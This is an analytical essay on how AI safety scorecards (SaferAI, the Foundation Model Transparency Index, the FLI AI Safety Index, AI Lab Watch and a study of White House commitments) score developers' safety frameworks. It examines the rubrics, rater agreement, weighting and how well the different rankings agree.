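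The full definitions also refer to how complete a developer's implementation appears to be, although the raters read only the frameworks. A rater therefore has to combine the amount of detail, the size of the gaps and the apparent maturity of the practice into one number.

Discretionary wording lowers the score, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". But the deduction isn't fixed and can be small. Naver scored 90% for the frequency of its testing because it specified an interval of three months or a sixfold increase in performance, even though it described quarterly evaluation only as "our goal". That wording therefore lowered its score by at most ten points.

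One researcher first scored the twelve developers on the 45 criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks (540 scores), and a second scored them on the 20 governance criteria (240 scores). Two more researchers then checked that the reasons for all the scores were sound and that the scores were consistent between developers. The team repeated this until few disagreements remained.

### From checklist to score

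SaferAI's score for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, combines scores on five criteria. Three concern how precisely the framework defines the tolerance, and two concern how the company arrived at it.

| Criterion | Weight | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined at least in words | 27% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Defined partly in numbers, with probabilities | 27% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
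| Defined fully in numbers, as severity times probability | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Input from the public or regulators | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Reasons for departing from other industries' norms | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk tolerance score, as published | | 16% | 22% | 13% | 4% |

The checklist for the criterion in the top row requires a clear and explicit tolerance for each type of risk, which can be a scenario instead of a number. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition earned 50% on that criterion. It earned 10% on the next because it contains numbers but doesn't state what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. OpenAI scored 0% on the third criterion, so its average across the three is 20%. These three criteria make up 80% of the risk tolerance score, and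 OpenAI scored 0% on the other two, so its risk tolerance score is 0.8 × 20%, or 16%.

Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension, which is a quarter of the total score, so it is worth 8.75 points out of 100. OpenAI got 1.4 of those 8.75 points.

No developer reached 25% on risk tolerance, which seems to suggest that all twelve are vague about it. The individual scores are harder to interpret. xAI gave a threshold of "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but only for misuse, not for the risk of losing control of a model. Meta listed outcomes for each of its risk domains, including "widespread economic damage" from scams. Meta scored 75% and xAI 50%, apparently because Meta covered its risks more fully. A count of vague words would have favored xAI, because it would include Meta's "widespread" but not xAI's figures.

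Google DeepMind's 10% has more to do with wording. The company referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. But the score also reflects a missing commitment, because the framework clearly stated that it set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The scores in the second row are odd. Meta received 10% for hoping that publishing its approach would encourage work on quantifying risks. xAI received nothing, although it had published figures for deaths and damage, much as OpenAI had. This may be because xAI's figures covered only misuse, but it is still hard to see why they scored lower than Meta's stated hope.

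### The results

The overall scores run from 8% to 34%. The table also gives the number of criteria on which each developer scored zero.

| Developer | Overall | Risk tolerance | Zeros out of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 12 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 15 |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 22 |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 20 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25 |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 29 |
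| xAI | 16% | 13% | 36 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 3% | 29 |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 38 |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 42 |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 38 |

The median is 18%. Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind, whereas the Future of Life Institute ranks them the other way round.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They take this as evidence that much stronger frameworks are already feasible. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since at least one company has published each of these commitments, but a company may find it easier to publish a commitment than to keep it.

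The 54% figure is probably somewhat too high, however, because it uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, and the highest score is the one most likely to be an overestimate. If twelve frameworks were equally good on some criterion and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 16 points too high on average. Real differences between the developers make the bias smaller but don't remove it.

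### How much of a low score is silence

Of the 780 scores, 331 (42%) are zeros. Another 392 (50%) are between 10% and 50%, and only 57 (7%) are 75% or higher. If every criterion counted equally, the zeros would account for about 52% of the points the developers lost.

Most of those zeros are omissions. But five of the criteria require numbers, so a framework that covers the topic only in words can get a zero on them, as Meta's did on the criterion for a fully quantified risk tolerance. These five criteria produced 45 of the zeros. Without them, omissions still account for about 45% of the lost points, so a low total is not necessarily a sign of vague writing.

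Comparing Anthropic with Cohere illustrates the same point. Anthropic's unweighted average over the 65 criteria is about four times Cohere's. Anthropic scored above zero on nearly twice as many criteria (53 to Cohere's 27), and its average on those criteria was twice Cohere's average on its own (42% to 21%). These two ratios multiply to about four, so in this sense half of Anthropic's advantage comes from addressing more topics.

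The scores in the middle are harder to untangle. One criterion is whether a developer precisely defines its safeguards against misuse for every level of risk. Four developers scored 50% on it for different reasons:

- Anthropic described its safeguards in detail for one level but gave only general aims for the next, such as "defense in depth". This is vagueness.
- G42 defined safeguards for its first three levels and none for the fourth. This is omission.
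- OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" in some detail without committing to use them. The problem is weak binding force.
- Google DeepMind described measures that its response "may include", leaving the company free to choose. This is discretion.

A codebook that recorded these properties separately would give the four frameworks four different results. Lower on the scale, G42 and Anthropic both scored 25% on internal audit, also for different reasons. G42 made a fairly clear promise of independent internal audits, but it is too narrow for the criterion because the audits only check whether the company is following its policy, not whether its safeguards work. Anthropic mentioned "independent validation" of its risk assessments without specifying an internal audit function, so it is unclear who would do the work.

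A high score doesn't guarantee exact wording. G42 scored 90% for defining the security its models need at each level of capability. In one definition, it says theft by certain attackers should be "highly unlikely", which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. The score is defensible because this criterion requires only a description in words, but a coder measuring vagueness would mark the phrase.

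### Criteria that come closer to measuring vagueness

SaferAI has separate criteria for words and numbers on four topics. Comparing the two kinds of criteria shows how exact the frameworks are on a topic they address.

| Topic | Average score for a definition in words | Average score for a definition in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 28% | 12% |
| Security against theft of a model | 45% | 5% |
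| Safeguards against misuse | 33% | 2% |
| Risk tolerance | 28% | 0% |

Developers describe the security they need fairly well but almost never quantify it. The gap between the two columns is better evidence about vagueness than the overall score, because a framework that ignores a topic scores zero in both and adds nothing to the gap.

It is still incomplete evidence because a commitment can be exact without a number, for example by naming the person who must approve a release.

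The criterion for testing frequency also measures little besides exactness. Anthropic scored 100% on it, the only full mark among the 780 scores, because it specified intervals in both time and computing power. Microsoft scored 75%, Google DeepMind 10% and OpenAI zero. Yet OpenAI has the second-highest total, while Naver, which scored 90% on this criterion, has the second-lowest. The overall ranking would therefore be a poor guide to which companies have told outsiders when they will test their models.

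SaferAI's criteria cover whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation because a developer could score well for a threshold that is far too lenient. It is an advantage for a study of vagueness, where leniency doesn't matter.

### Agreement that nobody measured

The published method includes no agreement coefficient, and one can't be calculated from the first round of scores because only one researcher scored each criterion before the review. The reviewers saw those scores before forming their own views, and people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. The four colleagues ended with few disagreements, but another team using the same checklists might still have reached different scores.

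The division of labour creates a further problem. Scores of 75% or more make up 15% of the governance scores but only 4% of the rest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is more mature because companies can borrow practices from banking and nuclear power, while good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. This is plausible, but a different researcher scored governance and may have been more generous. The reviewers might have corrected such a difference, though they checked consistency between developers rather than between dimensions. It would have been worse for each researcher to score half the developers on all the criteria, because a generous scorer would then have distorted the ranking. Having both researchers score everything would have avoided both problems.

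Scoring error matters most where the totals are close. Suppose a second team's scores differed from SaferAI's by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points per criterion. With SaferAI's weights, the standard error would be about 1.5 points for a developer's total and about 2.1 points for the gap between two developers. Gaps of less than about four points, such as Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, could then easily be due to chance. Random error would not explain Anthropic's 26-point lead over Cohere, but scorers consistently favouring Anthropic might.

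To replace this guesswork, a second rater could score ten criteria for all twelve developers without seeing the existing scores, which would take 120 judgements. The analyst could then calculate an ordinal alpha and check how often the two raters agreed that a framework did not address a criterion at all. The raters would probably agree much more often on these zero scores than on whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

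### Whose weights, and whose framework

SaferAI set the weights according to its own view of what matters. Coverage of the main known risks counts for 5% of the total, while a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings counts for less than 0.2%. All twelve developers scored zero on this promise, which a different team might have treated as a serious failing.

The ranking also depends on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI on governance by 49% to 35%, but OpenAI has the higher average on the other three dimensions. OpenAI would rank first if the weight for governance were cut from 25% to less than about 19% and the other dimensions shared the difference. No calculation can establish the right weight for governance, so the analyst can only report how much the ranking depends on it.

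SaferAI discloses that it also helped write G42's framework. G42 came third and received five of the fifteen scores of 90%, more than any other developer. These scores could be deserved, since a company advised by risk-management specialists may well write a framework with the features they recommend, and G42's does commit to an annual external audit and a dedicated risk committee. But scorers may also read familiar wording more generously, and readers of the ratings can't tell how much this affected the result. The simplest solution would be for someone outside SaferAI to score G42's framework, which would take only 65 judgements.

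Anthropic's score has a different problem because it describes version 2.2 of the company's policy, which has been superseded by the substantially changed version 3.0. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic scored 50% on SaferAI's pause criterion partly because of this commitment, but version 3.0 removed the promise to pause unilaterally.

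Anthropic's latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has separate sections on risk reports and on how the company selects external reviewers and gives them access. A new assessment could therefore raise some scores and lower others.

### What published reasons allow

Stelling and colleagues accept that scoring involves judgement and that reasonable people might disagree about a passage. Their main response was to publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so that readers can check them and reach their own conclusions. The explanations and suggestions for improvement run to more than 100,000 words, or about 130 words per score. A reader who disagrees with a score can see which words the rater relied on, which a scorecard with only grades would not show.

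Because SaferAI published the parts of each score as well as the total, readers can find an error that the reviewers missed. Cohere, Nvidia and Naver each have 15% for a group of three criteria on capability thresholds, although none of them scored above 10% on any of the three. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so either the individual scores or the group score must be wrong. If the individual scores are right, the error adds about half a percentage point to each company's total, which is too little to matter much.

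Checking a score is still different from producing one independently. A reader who starts with SaferAI's number, quotation and argument will often find them reasonable, but might have found a different number just as reasonable. Few readers will check more than a handful of the 780 scores. Readers also can't tell from the quotations whether the rater overlooked a relevant passage unless they go back to the framework.

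The quotations could be more useful as raw material for new coding. Two coders, without seeing the percentages, could record whether each passage behind a score is exact, vague or discretionary, and how strongly it binds the company. They would also have to search the original frameworks for definitions and for anything SaferAI missed, particularly where the score is zero. This would still take much less work than starting from nothing, and it would separate the kinds of fault that a single percentage combines.

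## Yes-or-no indicators and their agreement rates

SaferAI's raters often had to decide whether a passage deserved 25% or 50%. A scorer can avoid that choice by splitting a broad question into narrow ones, answering each with yes (1) or no (0), and counting the yeses. For example, "How well does the framework deal with reporting to government?" becomes "Does it name the agency?" and "Does it set a deadline in days?"

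Two projects have scored AI companies on yes-or-no indicators and published how often their scorers agreed. One measures how much companies disclose, and the other measures whether they kept their promises to the White House. The agreement rates show how consistently people can score such indicators, which is relevant to a study of vagueness, though neither project set out to measure it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

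Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models such as GPT-4. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) uses 100 indicators to measure how open the models' developers are. Of these, 32 concern the resources that go into a model, 33 the model itself, and 35 its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the size of its model. The index scored ten developers using only what they had made public by 15 September 2023. The average score was 37 out of 100, and Meta had the highest, 54.

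Two researchers independently scored each company 0 or 1 on each indicator, recording a source and a written reason for each score. They discussed every disagreement until they settled on a score. The team then sent each company its 100 scores and reasons and gave it two weeks to object.

Bommasani and colleagues chose binary scores because a narrow question requires less judgement from the scorer and simple indicators are less likely to overlap. They accept that a finer scale could capture more information.

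The two researchers agreed on 852 of the 1,000 scores. Most disagreements arose because one of them overlooked something or because they interpreted the indicator differently. The agreement rate combines these two problems, though a better search would fix the first and a clearer rule would fix the second. Coders reading a single short framework should have less trouble with overlooked documents.

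The index has had two more editions, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Companies | Pairs of company and indicator | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 14 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 (estimate) |
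| 2025 | 13 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.69 to 0.78 (estimate) |

The two estimates assume that both scorers gave 1s at the same rate as the final scores. For 2023, this assumption gives a kappa of 0.68, close to the published 0.67. For 2025, the final average of 41 points gives 0.78, but company replies that year updated 18.9 indicators on average, so the scorers may have given fewer points at first. If every update added a point, the average before the replies was about 22 and kappa was 0.69. Chance-corrected agreement may therefore have barely improved since 2024.

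### Better rules or a different way of collecting information?

The standard for each indicator stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, but the researchers searched for public documents themselves in 2023 and scored reports submitted by the companies in 2024. The reports should have made answers harder to overlook, yet agreement rose by only 0.1 points. The mix of companies also changed, which could have hidden a small benefit from the reports.

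In 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators. Each one now has notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. They replaced the old indicator for "data sources" with one for disclosing the five largest sources of each kind of data. Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered the information itself, using AI agents to help with the search and checking the results by hand.

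The 2025 edition went partway back to the 2023 method of collecting information, and agreement still rose, so clearer rules are the more likely explanation. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, since four points is about three standard errors if the pairs are independent.

The choice of companies may also have raised the agreement rate. Chance agreement is 76% for xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14 points, but 50% for a company with 50 points. A sample with more companies with very high or very low scores can therefore have higher agreement under the same rules. To find out how much the new rules helped, the team could score the same companies with the old and new indicators, or at least publish the agreement rate for each company.

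Rewriting the indicators also makes scores harder to compare over time. The average fell from 58 to 41 between 2024 and 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse. Some of the fall could come from different questions, different companies and the missing reports. Better evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

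### What happens when companies reply

All ten companies replied to their draft scores in 2023. Eight contested specific scores, 70 in total, and those eight gained a net ten points between them. Bommasani and colleagues rejected most of the objections but found that many came from misunderstandings, which helped the team tighten its definitions.

Letting companies contest their scores is an easy way to find passages that the coders missed, and anyone coding frameworks should probably do the same. But it corrects only undeserved 0s, because a company has no reason to contest a 1 it didn't deserve. Having a third person recheck a random sample of the 1s as well would be fairer.

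The 2024 edition replaced the two-week window with several weeks of emails and video meetings, during which companies also disclosed new information. This furthers the index's aim of making companies more open, but it is a problem for measurement because the scoring process changes the openness it is meant to measure.

A study of vagueness needs a stricter rule. If a developer replies that "promptly" means within 48 hours, the coder should still mark the word as vague, because nobody reading the framework would know that. If the developer then adds the definition to its framework, the coder should treat the revised framework as a new version.

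### The White House commitments

Fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 verbatim excerpts and used each as an indicator. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the excerpt described. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

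Two of the authors independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as "substantial agreement". They don't give a chance-corrected coefficient, but the final scores allow an estimate. Of the 480 scores, 256 (53.3%) are 1s. If both scorers gave 1s at that rate, the agreement expected by chance is 0.533² + 0.467², or about 0.50, and kappa is

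(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

This kappa is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. It is only an estimate because the paper doesn't give each scorer's totals. But with two codes and 75.6% agreement, kappa can't be higher than 0.54 whatever those totals were, which is too low to be "substantial" on that scale. Wang and colleagues may have meant "substantial" in its everyday sense.

### When disagreement is evidence of vagueness

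Wang and colleagues say a core source of disagreement was the ambiguous wording of the commitments and doubt about how they applied to each company. Their clearest example is a general commitment to "protecting children", which could mean things as different as blocking AI-generated abuse images and monitoring young children's use of chatbots. Another source was that some companies' documents were much more detailed than others.

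If two careful readers know what a company did and still disagree about whether it kept its promise, the promise probably has borderline cases. Low agreement could then itself be a measure of vagueness.

This inference doesn't work when coders are judging the wording itself. Two coders may both mark "promptly" as vague every time they see it, so a framework full of such words could produce perfect agreement. If they disagree about whether a word is vague, the most likely cause is a codebook that doesn't clearly define which words count as vague.

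An unfinished codebook can cause disagreement even when readers are judging whether a company kept a promise. Wang and colleagues had to invent criteria because the White House text didn't specify what would count as keeping each commitment, and they wrote the detailed criteria during the scoring, as disagreements came up. Some of the 117 disagreements might not have happened if the scorers had started with the finished criteria, but the paper doesn't report a second test using them.

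A comparison with the 2023 index gives some support to the study's explanation. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both projects, and both used two scorers, binary scores and public documents. Agreement was 85% on the index's questions, which researchers had written to be easy to decide, and 76% on the study's indicators, which were taken from the White House's wording. But the companies and the scorers also differed, so the gap is fairly weak evidence.

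Wang and colleagues give only the total number of disagreements, 117, which would be about four per indicator if spread evenly. A breakdown by indicator would be more convincing. If vague wording was the main cause, the scorers should have disagreed often about protecting children and rarely about whether a company reports its model's capabilities.

A small experiment could isolate the effect of the wording. Suppose 20 readers get the same invented case, in which a model fails a safety test and the developer tells the government 14 days later. Each reader judges whether the developer kept a promise to report "promptly" and whether it kept a promise to report "within 30 days". If they split 11 to 9 on the first promise and all agree on the second, the difference must come from the wording, because the readers and the facts are the same.

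The experiment should also vary the delay. All 20 readers would presumably accept one hour as prompt and reject one year, so testing only one of these delays could make a vague promise look exact. The range of delays over which readers disagree would show how vague the word is.

The readers' instructions shouldn't define the vague word being tested, because a rule that "promptly" means within seven days would bring agreement close to 100% without making the framework any clearer. The commitment to protect children had a similar problem. The finished criteria require a company to partner with organisations that fight child sexual abuse material. Scorers can apply that rule consistently, but the researchers wrote it, and a company could not have found it in the commitment. Meta got the point for its partnerships, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the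 detection of child exploitation.

### Points for promises that don't apply

One of the commitments was to watermark AI-generated audio and images, or otherwise make their origin traceable. Companies whose flagship models generate neither got all four points by default. This helped make it the highest-scoring commitment, with an average of 92% overall and 84% among the eight companies that do make such models. Apple, which makes an image generator but had published no evidence of watermarking, scored zero.

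Palantir also got three default points for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the team didn't consider it a frontier developer. Altogether, 36 of the 256 points are defaults. Removing these points and the matching indicators cuts Palantir's score from 47% to 30% and Cohere's from 43% to 35%. Anthropic's falls from 80% to 77%, level with Google's.

Palantir's default points also explain an inconsistency in the paper. The average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract and introduction, and the introduction lists Palantir among the companies with zero. The average in the results section is 22.9%, which includes Palantir's three points. The overall average also varies, from 52% in the full version's abstract to 53.3% in its body and 54% in the abstract of the shorter version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings.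 The company scores listed in the text average 52.5%, because Palantir has three points fewer there than in the table of scores, and Scale AI has one fewer. Scale AI's extra point in the table looks like a mistake, since according to the written reasons it didn't earn that point.

The differences are too small to affect the estimate of kappa, but they raise Palantir from 37% to 47%. Leaving an inapplicable indicator out of both the points and the total is safer. Default points can also inflate agreement. If both scorers gave all 36 default points, they agreed on 327 of the remaining 444 pairs, or 74%.

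### What a yes or no leaves out

On a binary scale, a near miss gets the same score as a complete failure. A company got the point for red-teaming coverage only if it tested for all five kinds of risk in the commitment. Google got 0 because its tests covered many risks but not the effects of tool use. Palantir also got 0, because the team found no evidence of any tests. Anthropic got 1, though the team's written reason for the score doesn't mention tool use or self-replication, two of the five risks. On a graded scale, an inconsistency like this might change a score by only a fraction of a point.

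A score of 0 can also fail to distinguish omission from vagueness. Wang and colleagues gave a 0 both to a company with no relevant documents and to one whose documents were not sufficient evidence. Similarly, a point on the 2025 transparency index for disclosing risk thresholds doesn't by itself show whether a threshold is a number or a phrase like "substantially accelerating".

Splitting a commitment into indicators can change what it requires. The White House text let companies either set up a new bounty for reporting flaws in their AI systems or add those systems to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues treated these options as two separate indicators, so Google, which had extended its existing programme, scored 50%, as did four other companies that had done one of the two. The average for this commitment was 34%, but it would have been 50% if either action had earned full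 marks. A codebook should put alternative ways of meeting a commitment in one indicator.

Wang and colleagues point out that many small binary indicators can add up to a finer scale. For a promise to report incidents to the government, a coder could ask these questions:

1. Does the framework mention reporting incidents to the government?
2. Does it commit the developer to doing so?
3. Does it give a deadline that a reader could check?

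Three noes mean the framework omits the topic. Two yeses and a no mean it makes a commitment without a checkable deadline, and the coder can then record whether the deadline is vague or missing.

For the third question, a study of vagueness should report the agreement rate only for topics the framework mentions. Suppose two coders apply the question to 100 topics, and the framework doesn't mention 60 of them. The coders will easily agree on "no" for those 60. If they also agree on 28 of the other 40, their overall agreement is 88%, but it is only 70% on the topics where they had wording to judge.

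## Expert panel grades and why scorecards disagree

An expert panel can grade a company's whole approach at once instead of answering dozens of narrow questions. The best-known example for AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Panel members can consider things that no checklist anticipated, but outsiders have very little evidence they can use to check the grades.

### How the panel produces a grade

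For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Most of it came from company documents, news reports and benchmark results. The staff also sent out a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

Seven experts then graded the companies, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert graded some or all of the domains, giving every company one letter grade per domain and deciding how much each indicator should count. The staff converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them to get each company's domain scores. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

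The safety frameworks domain has four indicators, which match the four dimensions of SaferAI's rubric. SaferAI gave the Institute the evidence behind its own ratings but left the grading to the panel. The grading sheet describes each letter roughly as follows.

| Grade | Description |
|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive, with clear thresholds, safeguards and governance |
| B | Robust, with defined thresholds and minor gaps in scope or clarity |
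| C | Basic, without clear thresholds or detail on governance |
| D | Weak, with vague risk identification and safeguards |
| F | No credible framework |

This scale treats vagueness and omission as degrees of the same fault, and it has no obvious place for a framework like xAI's, which is exact about some things and omits others. According to the grading sheet, xAI set numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but it tied no safeguards to them and identified no oversight body. xAI got a D, while Google DeepMind got a C, although the sheet describes its thresholds as qualitative throughout. That order may well be right for safety, but a coder recording only how exact the thresholds are would reverse it.

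### What an outsider can't calculate

The Future of Life Institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so nobody outside the Institute can calculate a margin of error or an agreement coefficient. If five experts give a company an average grade of C, they might all have given it a C, or they might have given it an A, a B, a C, a D and an F. The average is 2.0 in both cases, but the standard error is zero in the first and about 0.7, or roughly two grade steps, in the second. The Institute also doesn't report how many experts graded each domain. Alaga and colleagues, who proposed surveys of this kind, wanted more than 20 graders and wanted the spread of grades to be published.

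The experts' comments, which the Institute quotes without names, don't show what grade each expert gave. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, though the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally during that period. One expert wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The summary of the panel's views also praises the framework's detailed definitions and risk tiers. The critic may have given a low grade that the others outweighed, or a fairly high one despite the complaint.

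How the experts weighted the indicators is also unknown. They could explain this on the grading sheet, but didn't have to. A reader can change the weight for governance in SaferAI's scores and see whether the ranking changes, but can't do this with the panel's grades, or tell how much a vague threshold lowered a company's grade.

Even the averages are incomplete, because the Institute publishes numbers for the overall scores but only letters for the domains. It seems to round down, since Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 counts as a C+ and a B- starts at 2.7. If it rounds domain scores the same way, Anthropic's B- for its framework could be anything from 2.7 to just under 3.0, and OpenAI's C+ anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. The gap between them could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.7.

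Rounding can also make a trivial change look like a decline. OpenAI's overall score was 2.31 in the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index and 2.28 in the next one, which moved it from C+ to C in the main table (the grade is still C+ in the later edition's text). If five experts graded each domain, lowering three of their 30 grades for OpenAI by one step would be enough to cause this drop. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, so the score could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

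It makes sense to keep each expert's grades confidential, because the experts' names are public and some might grade less frankly if companies could see who had given them a failing grade. But the Institute could publish the number of graders and the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

### Grading companies that have no framework

These are the Summer 2026 grades for safety frameworks, with the documents that the Future of Life Institute listed for the panel.

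| Company | Documents | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 and Frontier Compliance Framework | B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | C |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 and Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | C- |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No framework; signed Chinese industry commitments | D- |
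| Alibaba Cloud | No framework; signed Chinese industry commitments | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework; signed Chinese industry commitments | F |
| Mistral | No framework; signed the Seoul commitments | F |

The last four companies should all have received an F, according to the descriptions on the grading sheet. The Institute explains that they got some credit for signing general commitments, although one expert dismissed these as generic. Z.ai and Alibaba got slightly more credit because they have dedicated safety teams, which seems to be why they finished above DeepSeek.

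A safety team is relevant to how safe a company is, but it isn't part of a framework. Z.ai, which has published nothing to grade, was graded only one step below xAI. Anyone using these grades to study vagueness should drop the four companies without frameworks.

The sheet's list of documents is also out of date. It includes xAI's framework from August, although xAI had published a newer one in December 2025, about five months before the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

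### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI scored Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%, but the Institute's panel ranked DeepMind above Meta. DeepMind also scored higher on a third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, with 20% overall to Meta's 5%.

Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone. It covered companies' work on extreme risks, including testing for dangerous capabilities, preparing for models that scheme against their developers, protecting model weights and publishing safety research. He weighted each category by its importance for safety and by how informative the evidence was.

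In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard site as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why it had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 37% meant, which is a fair question about any of these scorecards. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

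The scorecards rank Meta and DeepMind differently, possibly because they use different documents, use different indicators and weights, or have raters who judge the same passage differently.

SaferAI read only frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also covered research and other public information. The seven companies on AI Lab Watch scored between 0% and 70% for helping safety research, but none scored above 5% for protecting model weights and code. Because the research scores vary so widely, that category can have a large effect on the ranking even if its weight is modest. A company that publishes a lot of safety research could therefore do well on AI Lab Watch with a vague framework.

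The Institute's panel also saw some evidence from outside the frameworks. According to its sheet, DeepMind's framework mentions no internal reporting channel or protection against retaliation, but the company shared a whistleblowing policy in its survey response. SaferAI's raters would not have counted that policy.

SaferAI finished its assessment before February 2026, and Meta and DeepMind both published new versions of their frameworks in April. These new versions probably don't explain the different order, because the Future of Life Institute's panel had already given DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ in the Winter 2025 edition.

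**Indicators and weights.** The Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for this domain but not its equal weights. SaferAI scored the two companies as follows.

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% |

Meta is ahead on three dimensions, but DeepMind has a seven-point lead on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and security. If risk treatment counted for more than about 32% of the total instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, DeepMind would rank above Meta. An expert could therefore accept SaferAI's score on every dimension and still rank DeepMind above Meta.

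The panel's comments fit this explanation. Panelists credited DeepMind for matching security levels to capabilities, which is part of risk treatment, and Meta for its threat modelling, which is part of risk identification. SaferAI also scored Meta highly for modelling risks. So the two sets of raters seem to have noticed similar strengths, and may have differed mainly over which mattered more.

**Judgement of the same passage** is the hardest cause to isolate, because the panel didn't publish a grade for each indicator. xAI's framework allows the closest comparison. The Institute's staff cited the framework's figures for deaths and damage and told the panel that xAI defined its risks "quantitatively in terms of severity", but SaferAI gave xAI 0% on both of SaferAI's numerical criteria for risk tolerance.

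This apparent disagreement about a passage comes mostly from a difference in criteria, since SaferAI's also require a probability. To measure differences in judgement alone, two groups of raters would have to apply the same criterion to the same passage without seeing each other's answers.

SaferAI may also have read DeepMind's framework more harshly than the panel did. Stelling and colleagues say their score reflects the framework's greater reliance on discretionary phrases. The panel's published comments on DeepMind focus instead on unclear decision-making authority, the lack of an audit mechanism and the weakened promise to pause. The experts may have noticed the discretionary wording and thought it unimportant, or they may have relied on the staff's summaries, which paraphrase many of the commitments.

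### How closely do the rankings agree?

SaferAI and the Institute have both graded the frameworks of five developers. Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, measures how similar their two rankings are, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

| Developer | SaferAI rank | Index rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
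| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. With n developers and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

With only five developers, a correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. If the panel had ranked the developers at random, each of the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders would have been equally likely. One of them matches SaferAI's exactly, and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so five orders have a rho of at least 0.9. Another five have a rho of −0.9 or lower. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be significant with this few developers.

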